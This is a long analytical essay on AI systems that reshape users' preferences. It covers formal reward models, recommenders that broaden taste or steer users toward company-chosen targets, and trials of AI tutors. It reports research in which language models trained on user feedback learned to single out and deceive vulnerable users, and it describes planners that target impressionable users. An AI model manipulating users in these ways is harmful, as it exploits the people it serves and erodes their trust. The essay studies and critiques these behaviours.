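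| A toddler tastes spinach ten times | Too young; later approval likely | Honest, though explanations must wait | Can refuse a spoonful; the taste may last | Yes, a wider diet | A clear benefit, but no consent |
| Chinese pupils study the new politics textbooks | No; the course is compulsory | Partly; some real information, little chance to dispute it | Couldn't stop; may revise their views later | Mixed | Useful knowledge, but no consent or exit |
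| A counsellor promises a man that he will become straight | Yes, but because of a false belief | No | Can stop going; any harm may last | No | He agrees and can leave, but she has misled him |

Whether a person can undo a change hardly separates these cases, since Daniel probably can't and nobody thinks he needs to. Whether a person can stop is more informative, but the counsellor wrongs her client even though he can stop at any time. Finley and the toddler score similarly on the four tests, yet most people would judge their cases differently. The toddler's parents chose spinach for her sake, and none of the tests covers motive.

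## Formal models of a machine that can change its user's preferences

The usual way to formalise an AI tutor's aims does not allow for a pupil whose wants change. In a Markov decision process, the model behind most reinforcement learning, the world is in some state, the system takes an action, the world moves to another state, and a fixed reward function assigns that step a number. Training favours the behaviour that earns the largest total. When the rewards stand for what a user wants, the model assumes that she will keep wanting the same things whatever the system does.

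*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Its dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a set of "cognitive states", which cover the person's preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she rates things. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move her from one state to another. Each reward function also scores steps that happen while she is in a different state, so the model can represent a man who, when sober, objects to what he will enjoy when drunk.

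### Bob and Diana

In one example, Bob initially wants nothing to do with conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can either show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original preferences.

| | Leave him alone | Show him conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

A designer might reasonably maximize "real-time" reward, rating each step by the values Bob has at that step. Over *H* steps, showing him conspiracies every time gives −100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100*H* − 200, while leaving him alone gives 10*H*. With two steps the totals are 0 and 20, so the system leaves him alone. With three they are 100 and 30, so it converts him by showing him conspiracies.

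Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two cognitive states. A system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will permanently change a person's cognitive state if she would then give higher ratings, on average, than she ever would without the change. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found something similar in training. Language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

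In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which makes her energetic, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. While she is tired, she wants no nudges. Once energetic, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. The numbers are exactly the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would welcome the nudge. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right behaviour may be impossible to work out from the mathematics alone.

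One could reply that the numbers leave out too much. Carroll and colleagues partly agree, but doubt that designers could ever include everything relevant. The missing facts include some that the four tests depend on, such as whether the trainer told Diana the truth and whether she could switch it off. A designer who wants the system to treat her differently from Bob has to add those facts.

### Whose values should count

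Suppose an AI tutor offers music lessons. A lesson is worth −1 to a novice and +1 to a music lover, and an hour without one is worth 0 to both. One lesson permanently turns the novice into a music lover. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose, and the table applies five of them to a course of *H* lessons.

| Objective | Values used to rate the lessons | Total for *H* lessons | When the tutor teaches |
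|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the pupil has at each lesson | *H* − 2 | If *H* is more than 2 |
| Initial reward | The novice's | −*H* | Never |
| Final reward | Those the pupil ends up with | *H* | Always |
| Natural-shift reward | Those the pupil would have had without the tutor | −*H* | Never |
| Unambiguous desirability | The novice's and the music lover's, separately | −*H* and *H* | Never |

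Real-time reward leads the tutor to teach for the same reason that it leads the other system to convert Bob. The reward gained after the person has changed makes up for the early loss.

Final reward is more permissive still. A system maximizing it would convert Bob even if it had only one step, because the converted Bob rates his own conversion at 100. In effect, the system aims for later approval. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them.

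Initial reward protects both Bob and the novice, but it can lock people into the preferences they started with. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, and would pull him back if he lost interest. Initial reward can also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. A system that served only his initial values would push him into poetry and keep him there.

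Natural-shift reward avoids some of this by using the values a person would have developed anyway. If a girl would have come to love music through her friends by age 15, the reward uses those later values. But if she lived in a house without music and would have stayed indifferent to it, the tutor has no reason to teach her. This objective therefore doesn't reward helping people develop in ways they wouldn't have managed alone.

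### A veto for every self

Carroll and colleagues propose unambiguous desirability as a way to permit some influence without first deciding which influence is legitimate. A system may follow a plan only if the plan is at least as good as inaction according to every reward function the person could come to have. A plan of two music lessons fails this test because, by the novice's values, the lessons are worth −2 and inaction is worth 0.

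Suppose the novice also values gaining the ability to appreciate music at 3. Two lessons are now worth −2 + 3 = 1 to the novice and at least 2 to the music lover, so the tutor may give them. It may also give a third, which brings the novice's total to 0. It may not give a fourth, because that would bring the novice's total to −1, even though by then the pupil loves the lessons and no longer holds the novice's values.

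The novice's rating of 3 has to apply to an ability, such as being able to follow a solo, which the model can record as a fact about the world. In the basic model, people can't directly rate a change in their own reward functions, so Pettigrew's Giang, who wished he valued frivolity more, couldn't express that wish. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model to allow such wishes. The novice must also know enough about the ability to rate it, and someone engaged in what Callard calls aspiration may not.

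Kanwal and Tran object that this rule would often recommend inaction, as it does for both Bob and Diana. But it doesn't in another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, where Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would rate staying undecided as the worst outcome whether still undecided, a cook or a teacher, so the system may encourage either career.

The rule can also be too lax. Carroll and colleagues present it as a generalisation of Pettigrew's idea that people should agree, before and after a nudge, that it helped. Like that idea, it fails the eager man, because it would let a system encourage him to adopt. It allows this because it compares options by one set of values at a time and never compares one self's ratings with another's.

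Real-time reward, which scores each step by the user's preferences at that step, compares ratings across her different selves and can favor a course that all of them oppose. For example, an app might be able to put its user in a euphoric mood. In her ordinary mood, she rates a step at 5 if the app leaves her alone and 0 if it works on her mood. When euphoric, she rates the same two choices at 25 and 20. She prefers to be left alone in either mood. But over three steps, working on her mood twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, while leaving her alone throughout scores 15. The veto would stop the app from doing this, which is a good reason to keep some form of the veto.

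### Kanwal and Tran's five constraints

Kanwal and Tran model a system that tries to improve its best estimate of the person's well-being over time, subject to five constraints. They give formulas for four and describe the last only in words.

- Inner coherence: a person has momentary wants, practical goals, a sense of who she is and abstract values. Conflict between these layers, added up over time, must stay below a limit.
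- Reflective endorsement: judging by the values she has at the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with how things went compared with what could readily have happened instead.
- Bounded influence: her preferences must stay close to where they would have been under some baseline, both at each moment and in total.
- Epistemic integrity: on average, errors in the factual beliefs behind her preferences must not grow.
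- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should protect her ability to shape her own future.

Reflective endorsement corresponds to only half of the consent test, because it doesn't require the person to agree beforehand. It relies on the person's final values, so Elsa's cult would satisfy it by making her glad she joined.

Epistemic integrity is the closest to truthfulness, but it covers only factual error. The dance studio told the widower nothing false, so it would pass that test.

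Bounded influence partly substitutes for reversibility because it limits how far a person's preferences can move. None of the five conditions guarantees that the person can exit. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) has a similar list that does include being able to "refuse or exit", along with having meaningful options, understanding the consequences and being able to revise one's ends.

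Empowerment corresponds to capability expansion, though it aims more at keeping options open than at adding new ones. Inner coherence has no counterpart among the four tests, and it may favor the wrong kind of change. Daniel was bored at his first concerts but wanted to understand the music, while Elsa may have felt no conflict once the drugs had worked.

Motive is missing here too. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) comes closer to including it with the idea of a "manipulation externality", which covers only preference changes that another agent strategically induces. But a good music teacher also sets out to change her pupils' preferences, so the definition would need to specify whose benefit the agent intends.

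### Compared with what?

A bounded-influence rule limits the total gap between a user's preferences and a baseline, so whether a system satisfies it depends on the baseline chosen. Suppose a pupil's liking for music would stay at 2 out of 10 without lessons, and an AI tutor raises it by 1 point a week for five weeks. Measured against no lessons, the weekly gaps are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a total of 15. Measured against a human tutor who would have raised it by 0.8 points a week, the gaps are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, a total of 3. With a limit of 10, the AI tutor's lessons break the rule under the first baseline but satisfy it under the second.

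If the baseline is no lessons, the total also keeps growing after the course ends. It rises by 5 every week that a pupil's liking for music stays at 7, whereas a craze that raises her liking by 5 for only three weeks adds 15. Over a long period, the rule therefore penalizes education more than passing obsessions. This counts against the rule, because many of the best changes are permanent.

Researchers who try to stop AI systems from causing unwanted side effects have faced the same problem. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) favors a "stepwise" baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the system is penalized only once for a lasting change. This has a serious drawback when applied to preferences, because a patient cult could change a recruit's preferences by any amount as long as each step was small.

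Comparing an action with inaction works better when the goal is fixed. *DICE* (2026) scores each possible action by an AI tutor as the student's expected progress afterwards, minus the expected progress if the tutor doesn't intervene. It estimates both values using simulated students and an AI judge. A negative score means the tutor would have done better not to intervene. This comparison makes sense for algebra, where the right answer doesn't depend on how the student has changed.

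Inaction isn't always a fair baseline, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledge, because a person left alone may be developing an addiction. A human tutor is often a better comparison for a child who will have lessons anyway. If two lessons with a human are worth −3 to the novice and two with the AI are worth −2, even the novice's veto no longer blocks the AI's lessons. But this baseline assumes that the child should have lessons at all and that whatever human teachers do is acceptable, including teaching from the Chinese politics textbooks.

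*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes another baseline, an assistant that always leaves the decision to the human. This suits adults, but not a small child who can't yet make the decision.

### Measuring empowerment

Researchers often measure empowerment by the amount of information, in bits, that a person's actions could carry about what happens next. In a predictable world, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable futures the person could bring about. A piano has 88 keys, so there are 88<sup>10</sup> possible sequences of ten notes, which is about 65 bits of empowerment. Years of lessons wouldn't change this figure, because a beginner can press any key, just as a concert pianist can.

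*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares this with a measure of how likely a person would be to reach each goal on a list if she tried. Lessons that raised her chance of getting through a sonata from 10 to 90 per cent would greatly increase her score. The paper also proves that an assistant maximising the older measure can prefer to give someone control over things irrelevant to her goals, even when it could have helped her reach all of them. The newer measure is much better for judging education, but somebody has to write the list, and a novice's own list may not include the sonata.

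Developers already use versions of the older measure. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains an assistant to write the predictable parts of a text and leave the more consequential choices to the human. This helps an expert in a hurry but could be a mistake for a pupil, who often needs to practise the predictable parts.

### Knowing which self is present

Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows the person's reward functions and how they change. Current systems fall well short of this. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on months of simulated conversation in which events in users' lives changed their preferences. All 25 chose preferences that users had since given up, and did so more often than chance errors would explain. Adding tools for searching or remembering the conversations didn't fix this, because users had mentioned the event but never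 said that their preference had changed. A tutoring system with this flaw might keep treating a pupil who has become keen as a reluctant novice.

A formal model can let preferences change while assuming that the assistant does not influence them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) does this by fixing the whole sequence of preferences before the assistant begins. This makes the mathematics easier but excludes the case that matters here, in which the assistant changes its user's preferences.

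Another approach is to deny that the novice's values change. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) model a person whose reward function stays the same while she gradually gets better at acting on it. They prove that in some settings an observer can infer what she wants, and that in others no method can guarantee this. On this reading, a novice who avoids music lessons has misjudged what she wants, and the tutor doesn't have to choose between her earlier and later preferences. That may well be true of some pupils. But the system that converted Bob could use the same model to treat him as having always wanted conspiracy theories without knowing it.

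## Recommender systems built to broaden taste

Most recommender systems predict what a person will click on, watch or play, and put those items at the top of the list. This can narrow someone's taste even if nobody intends it. If a man watches two videos about kitchen repair, the system shows him more. He watches some because they are in front of him, which gives the system more evidence that he wants little else. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (Sun, Akella and colleagues, 2023) calls this pigeonholing.

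Researchers disagree about how often recommendation feedback loops narrow people's choices. *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues, 2025) describes recent evidence on such loops as mixed and inconclusive. *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022) cites work by Nguyen and colleagues in which people who followed recommendations ended up with more varied choices than people who didn't. Exploring unfamiliar content is also distinct from having diverse listening habits. *The Dynamics of Exploration on Spotify* (Mok, 2022) reports that younger listeners tried unfamiliar content less than older ones did, yet had more diverse listening.

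A recommender system that plans ahead may shift a person's taste as well as narrow it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because the platform has more content for them. They simulated users whose choices were more predictable if they had certain tastes. A system trained for long-term engagement drove most of these users towards one such taste, and a system that considered only the next click did so less strongly. The researchers built the incentive to shift tastes into their simulation, so the result shows how a shift could happen but doesn't measure how common it is.

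### Wider lists and a slider

The simplest remedy is to change the ranking. Sun and colleagues did this on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films from users' ratings. They grouped its films into 24 clusters by their characteristics. The usual algorithm still scored films for each user, but the new page showed 24 films, one high-scoring film from each cluster. Users could narrow the selection with a slider. At its lowest setting, the films came from about five similar clusters.

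For six weeks in late 2022, the researchers randomly gave 1,859 active users the usual home page, one with a row of broad recommendations, or one with the row and the slider. Among people whose past ratings covered a narrow range of films, those with the slider logged in about 8.3 times a month, compared with 5.7 for those with the usual page. They still logged in more often in the three months after the slider was gone. People with wider tastes saved fewer films to watch later when they had the slider, 0.69 per visit compared with 1.03 with the usual page.

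More frequent logins are the goal of training a system for engagement, and they don't show that anyone's taste broadened. Users with narrow tastes went on to rate films that were no more varied with the new pages than with the old one. Users moved the slider less than once each on average, so it is hard to attribute the extra visits to the control it gave them. The differences were small, and Sun and colleagues made many comparisons, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

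Some users don't want broader recommendations. A narrow list is useful to someone who wants a thriller for this evening. In interviews before the experiment, 12 of 16 users said they had felt pigeonholed, but six of the ten who said how they felt about this were neutral.

### Twenty mixes of electronic music

Porcaro and colleagues tested whether recommendations could change people's attitudes to electronic music. They recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who seldom listened to it. The study lasted 12 weeks, but participants received recommendations only in the middle four, as a three-minute mix every weekday. One group heard a different electronic genre each time, and the other heard only trance, a high-energy style. The researchers analysed data from the 94 people who took part regularly.

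The study measured openness by asking whether people would be willing to listen to an hour of electronic music once a month, once a fortnight and so on up to every day, with a point for each yes. Scores had risen slightly by the end of the mixes, but four weeks later the rise was no longer statistically significant. The typical participant had scored 4 out of 5 at the start, which left little room for an increase. The two groups' scores didn't differ significantly, although the paper's abstract links the rise to diversity.

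Variety had a clearer effect on curiosity. After each mix, people could open a playlist of the full tracks, for no extra pay. In a typical session, 15 people in the varied group opened it, compared with nine in the trance group. Some did so even after mixes that most of the group disliked. People can evidently want to hear more of something before they like it, as Daniel did with jazz.

The varied group seem to have kept some of what they learnt about electronic music for longer than their appetite for it. Before the mixes, 79 per cent of them disagreed that electronic music mostly has acoustic instruments. Afterwards only about half did, and the figure was much the same four weeks later.

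It is unknown whether they listened to more of it. Technical problems limited the listening records to 66 accounts, and Porcaro and colleagues used these only to describe the participants, not to test for a change. In a final survey, people rated their openness before the study at 2.9 out of 5 and their present openness at 3.5. This suggests a more lasting change than the repeated questionnaires found. The survey used different questions, but people looking back may also exaggerate how much they have changed, which is a reason for caution about later approval.

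### Exploring a genre of one's own choice

Porcaro and colleagues chose the music for their participants. *Personalized recommendations for music genre exploration* starts instead from the idea that people sometimes want a recommender to help them develop a new preference. Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, followed people who did this for six weeks. Participants picked one of 13 genres, most often classical, and received a playlist. The software gave each song in the genre a score:

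score = *w* × (fit with the listener's taste) + (1 − *w*) × (how typical it is of the genre)

The researchers randomly assigned people to start at either *w* = 0.8, which gives songs close to what they already like, or *w* = 0.2, which gives songs typical of the genre. From the second session on, people could set *w* themselves with a slider. Of the 338 people who completed two sessions, 251 completed all four.

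Those who had started with typical songs chose a less personalised setting in the second session, but this effect soon faded, and most people ended up near the middle. The share who played their list more than once fell from 86 per cent after the first session to 55 per cent after the third. Even so, people's most-played tracks on Spotify moved slightly towards the genre they had chosen.

Liang and Willemsen acknowledge that they can't tell whether their tool caused this, because everyone used it. The comparison between the two starting playlists is better evidence, since participants were assigned to them at random. People who started with typical songs moved further towards the genre. But participants were paid and were told to play the lists, and this listening may itself have counted towards their most-played tracks. A check some months later would show whether they kept listening without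 being asked.

Nonnemaker and colleagues tried a more gradual method. Their software links each song to the ten most similar ones and finds chains of songs that lead from the listener's favourites to a genre she has picked. She gets 20 songs at a time, and each batch is a step further along the chains. In one version, the software learns from her likes and dislikes which chains suit her. If she dislikes a song, the software becomes less likely to use that chain and others that have similar songs at the same point.

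Twenty-one people finished the experiment, each hearing 120 songs. On a seven-point scale, final liking for the new genre averaged 1.9 among those who went straight to it and 4.9 among those who approached it gradually. The first group had heard far more of the genre but liked it less, so mere exposure can't explain the result. A song halfway between a listener's favourites and the new genre may help her learn what to listen for.

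The study was very small, however, and some participants worked for the music video company that supplied the data. The version that learned from feedback did somewhat better than the one that didn't, but the difference could be due to chance. Nonnemaker and colleagues also measured liking during and just after the exploration, which is when Porcaro and colleagues found openness at its highest.

*Let Me Introduce You* (2026) proposes adding introductions to songs to encourage people to explore. This would make a playlist more like the museum tours in Arkansas, where an educator helped pupils find something in the pictures. An introduction can give a listener a reason to pay attention, which a well-chosen sequence of songs doesn't do by itself.

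### Planned paths to a target

The same gradual method can lead people to something they didn't choose. Zhu, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Influential Recommender System*, describe a system that leads a user to like a particular item, such as a new product that a company wants to promote. Later researchers call this proactive recommendation. In outline, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Take the user's history, the target item and an empty path.
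2. Choose the next item, using the history, the path so far and the target.
3. Add the item to the path.
4. Stop if it is the target or if the path has reached its maximum length. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

In one example, Eric has watched *Inception* and *The Matrix*, and the target is the romance *The Notebook*. The system leads him through *The Abyss*, *The Terminator* and *Avatar*, all directed by James Cameron. *Avatar* contains a love story, so the next film is Cameron's *Titanic*, and after that *The Notebook* seems a natural choice. The system learns which steps are natural from the order other people watched films in.

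It also estimates each user's "impressionability", meaning how readily they accept outside influence, and pursues the target more aggressively with impressionable users. This is considerate towards people who dislike leaving familiar ground, but it also means the system pushes hardest on those least likely to resist. The language models that Williams and Carroll trained learned to single out vulnerable users without anyone intending it, whereas the designers of this system built the feature in deliberately.

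Zhu and colleagues' system reached the target within 20 steps for 26 per cent of film viewers and 14 per cent of music listeners. The test used real people's histories, but another program estimated how likely they would be to accept each item, in place of the people themselves. For simplicity, the researchers assumed that users accept whatever the system recommends next.

Methods have improved since. *Leveraging LLMs for Influence Path Planning in Proactive Recommendation* (2024) has a language model plan the path from the user's history and demographic details. Its instructions require the path to include the target but forbid recommending the target straight away. Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *ProRL*, consider such planners too expensive for commercial use and train a smaller model by rewarding it for good paths:

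reward = *α* × (gain in interest in the target) + *β* × (rise in the target's rank) + *γ* × (average chance of accepting each step)

The gain in interest is the natural logarithm of the chance of accepting the target after the path, minus the natural logarithm of the chance before it. If a path raises the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the gain is about 2.3. On film data, Hou and colleagues achieved an average gain of 2.85, which corresponds to a 17-fold increase in the chance. The gain corresponds to a 12-fold increase for the language-model planner and a sixfold increase for Zhu and colleagues' system. These results come from simulated users, so real people might respond much less.

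The reward doesn't depend on whether the user is better off for liking the target. Hou and colleagues give the example of a streaming service that has just acquired an exclusive jazz catalogue and needs its users to go beyond their habits. They mention the importance of users' interests and ethical standards only in a closing statement. *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) observes that most earlier work doesn't clearly specify how targets are chosen. Its own method chooses them to give items fairer exposure, which is a better reason than selling a catalogue but still isn't mainly for the user's benefit.

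### Penalising shifts in taste

Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper proposes a safeguard against recommenders that move people's tastes. Before releasing a new system, a company would use records of what people saw and chose to model how their tastes change, and then try the system on simulated users. The researchers treat two sets of tastes as safe. One is the tastes a user had at the start. The other is the tastes she would have developed with a feed that chose items at random, which they call "natural preference shifts". They train the system to maximise a weighted total:

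score = (rating by current tastes) + *v*<sub>1</sub> × (rating by initial tastes) + *v*<sub>2</sub> × (rating by natural tastes)

An item therefore scores badly if it appeals only to tastes the system has created. In the simulation, the long-term system without this penalty scored 7.49 by users' current tastes but −0.08 by their initial ones. With the penalty, it scored 5.28 and 6.21, so it lost some engagement but served users' initial tastes much better.

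Education would score badly too, because a good course also consists mostly of things that only the changed person enjoys. In the earlier example of an AI music tutor, a course of *H* lessons was worth *H* − 2 by the pupil's current tastes, but −*H* both by her initial tastes and by those she would have had without the tutor. With equal weights, these add up to −*H* − 2, so the tutor never teaches.

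Reducing *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> to a quarter each would allow any course of five lessons or more. But with the same weights, a system that could plan six steps ahead would also turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because changing him would score 100 and leaving him alone would score 90.

Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes, and they don't want a system that keeps people's tastes fixed. Comparing against a random feed helps a little, because a random feed would play a pop fan some jazz. Her natural tastes might then be broader than her initial ones, and the penalty would allow some movement towards jazz. It would allow less movement towards anything that people learn only in a careful order. Carroll and colleagues also suggest using the measure to flag large shifts for investigation. This is the better use, because an investigator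 can find out whether the users wanted the shift.

### Who picked the destination

Suppose Priya and Tom both like pop. Priya asks her streaming service to introduce her to jazz, while Tom's service decides to interest him in jazz because it has bought a jazz catalogue. They get the same 40 songs in the same order. If their tastes change in the same way, the penalty treats the two cases alike, but the four tests treat them differently.

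Unlike Priya, Tom didn't consent. He is in much the same position as Finley, except that his service set out to give him the taste. Priya's consent isn't perfect, since designers can influence what people ask for. Liang and Willemsen, for example, listed the genres furthest from each person's current taste first, to encourage people to pick them. But Priya knew she was choosing a genre to explore, and she could have chosen blues.

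The designs also differ in truthfulness. Priya knows where the songs are leading, whereas Tom probably assumes the service picked each song because he would like it. His assumption is partly true, which makes it more misleading. The service could tell him that it has a new jazz catalogue and would like to interest him in it. Many listeners wouldn't mind, just as they don't mind a bookshop putting new books by the door. If Tom would have minded, the path fails the disclosure test. Simulated users can't show how many people would object.

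Both listeners can skip a song or close the app, and neither can be sure of losing a taste for jazz once it has formed. But Tom can't decide to stop a process he doesn't know about. The planner also selects songs he is likely to accept, so he may never hear one that makes him wonder what is going on. A patient cult that makes every step attractive works similarly, though Tom has far less at stake.

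Tom and Priya do equally well on capability expansion, since both learn to enjoy a rich kind of music. But Tom is lucky, because the same software could lead him to a gambling game and receive just as high a reward. Priya can also choose badly, but she has some reason to think jazz is worth her time, whereas the service can pick a target for Tom without any such reason.

A service could remove most of the difference by offering Tom the path openly and letting him accept, slow down or refuse. It would sell less jazz as a result, because some users would refuse.

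## AI tutors and coaches put to the tests

A pupil who opens an AI tutor to practise fractions is more like Priya than Tom, because she or her school picked the subject. Researchers have measured fairly often whether tutors change what pupils can do, but much less often whether they change what pupils want to do. She could get better at fractions while growing sick of them, or become keener on maths without improving.

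### Capability: what pupils can do afterwards

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Over four 90-minute sessions, some practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints based on teachers' guidance and withheld the answers, and the rest without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48 per cent and the hint-giving version by 127 per cent. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. Those who had used the hint-giving version scored the same as those who had practised without AI, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

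Later trials have had more mixed results. In a November 2026 Stanford review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found strong evidence of cause and effect in only 52 of 1,686 papers about AI in education. They conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand something than when it does their work for them, though neither use helps consistently.

One of the better results comes from Sierra Leone, where teachers used Google's Gemini in half their maths lessons for eight weeks. Among 1,423 pupils, those in the AI lessons gained about 0.26 of a standard deviation, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The teachers also set the objectives and led discussions, so the trial tested a way of teaching as well as a chatbot. In Britain, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that 66.2 per cent of pupils' attempts at problems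 on a new topic succeeded after tutoring from Google's LearnLM, against 60.7 per cent after tutoring from humans alone. That trial had only 165 pupils, and human tutors checked the AI's messages before sending them.

A much larger American trial was less encouraging. As Walker and colleagues summarise it, Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) added an AI tutor to a maths platform that 6,997 pupils in grades 6 to 8 were using. The pupils completed fewer questions and did no better overall on a later test.

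In a 2026 experiment by Cao and colleagues, 199 American college students learned more when the AI gave them the answer and an explanation straight away than when it started with encouragement and hints. So the Turkish trial does not mean that a tutor should always hold back the answer. It may matter more whether the student does any thinking, either before getting the answer or afterwards.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found some support for this. They had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI, and then tested them without it. The students who had used AI knew more, immediately and a week later. The gains lasted among those who had used it as a tutor but faded among those who had let it write for them. However, the students chose how to use it, so the keener ones may have been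 more likely to choose tutoring.

An AI tutor can pass the capability test, but a chatbot that does a pupil's homework will often fail it. Nobody has yet shown that the gains from AI tutoring last for years.

### Whether pupils come to care about the subject

The evidence on pupils' interests is thin. Kisida and colleagues counted how many children used their free coupons to return to the museum, but none of the trials that Walker and colleagues summarise reports whether pupils later sought out a subject on their own. Most researchers who ask about motivation at all rely on questionnaires.

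*Enhancing School Students' Self-Regulated Learning through Generative AI Support* (Fütterer, Bardach and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a chatbot can make a subject more interesting. In the trial, 241 German pupils studied physics or English with a chatbot. For some pupils, the chatbot added prompts about why the material was useful, and for others, prompts about how to study. Neither kind made pupils more interested than a standard chatbot did, and the prompts about how to study made the material seem less relevant to them. Because every pupil used a chatbot, the trial can't show how using one affected their interest.

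The most worrying result comes from giving AI to teachers. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly offered a teaching-support chatbot to teachers at a chain of Turkish schools. The teachers used it mostly to produce lecture material and exercises. Their pupils' intrinsic motivation fell by 0.11 of a standard deviation. The pupils found the courses less enjoyable, interesting and important, even though nobody had told them about the AI. The drop is small, but slightly larger than the rise in interest from half a day at the museum.

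Perhaps the teachers were less personally involved in the lessons. People often acquire a taste from someone who already has it, as Daniel did from his friend and the Mexican children from relatives who ate chilli. It is unclear whether a chatbot can set that sort of example.

Pupils may also come to like the tutor instead of the subject. In an English trial by Kreijkes and colleagues, 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 studied two passages using a chatbot, their own notes or both. They preferred the chatbot and found it more helpful, but they understood and remembered least when they used it alone. Contractor and Reyes found that students enjoyed learning more when they used AI, but students can enjoy a study session without wanting to learn more about the topic. In interviews for *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), some programming students said they enjoyed their work less when AI removed the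 struggle.

The clearest evidence that a chatbot can affect young people's ambitions comes from Chile, which is short of teachers. In *Can AI Replace Human Counselors at Scale?*, Ajzenman, Del Toro Mijares and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 41,000 students in their last year of school. To interest them in teaching, a chatbot called Kai exchanged WhatsApp messages with some students, and trained counsellors did the same with others. Among students who were already interested in teaching, Kai made them more likely to rank an education degree first when applying to university. The counsellors' effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. However, the Inter-American Development Bank reports that in an earlier round counsellors raised first-choice rankings by 1.25 percentage points, while a scripted bot had no clear effect.

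Kai mostly gave facts, whereas the counsellors offered more motivation and empathy. This suggests that Kai may have changed what students believed about teaching more than how much they valued it, like the man who went to the jazz club after learning that it booked better bands. If so, the study is weak evidence that chatbots can create new values. The students also didn't choose the goal. The partner, Elige Educar, was a non-profit organisation that aimed to recruit teachers (Ajzenman, 2024, *Humans versus Smartbots*). A student would want to know about that aim before taking career advice from Kai.

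### Exit: what is left without the tool

How well people manage after closing a chatbot is a more useful test than whether they can close it, since anyone can. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 1,222 adults, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, some people did 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a side panel and could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the panel without warning and set three more problems. People who'd had the AI solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

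That comparison was flawed. The researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants who worked alone but not those who copied the AI's answers. In the second experiment they screened everyone with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71 per cent of the final problems and the others 77 per cent. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, 10 per cent compared with 7, but this difference could easily be chance.

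The losses were concentrated among the 61 per cent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems and skipped 13 per cent, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent. The two groups had done about equally well on the first test, but they weren't assigned at random, and people who ask for answers may care less about fractions. Nobody lost money by skipping, and some people may have been annoyed that an easy task had become hard without becoming less persistent in general. The experiments show that a quarter of an hour with a chatbot that gives answers can leave people worse at what they do next, but not what a year of use would do.

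Studies of longer use are harder to interpret. In a university course on mathematical proof, *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found that students who used an AI chatbot more tended to score lower on the next exam. But among students with the same earlier exam scores, those with less confidence in their ability sent it more messages, so students who were already struggling may have been more likely to use it. One of the programming students in *Why Put in This Much Effort?* said that without AI, "I would probably fail the class." Four others also described confidence that seemed to depend on having AI.

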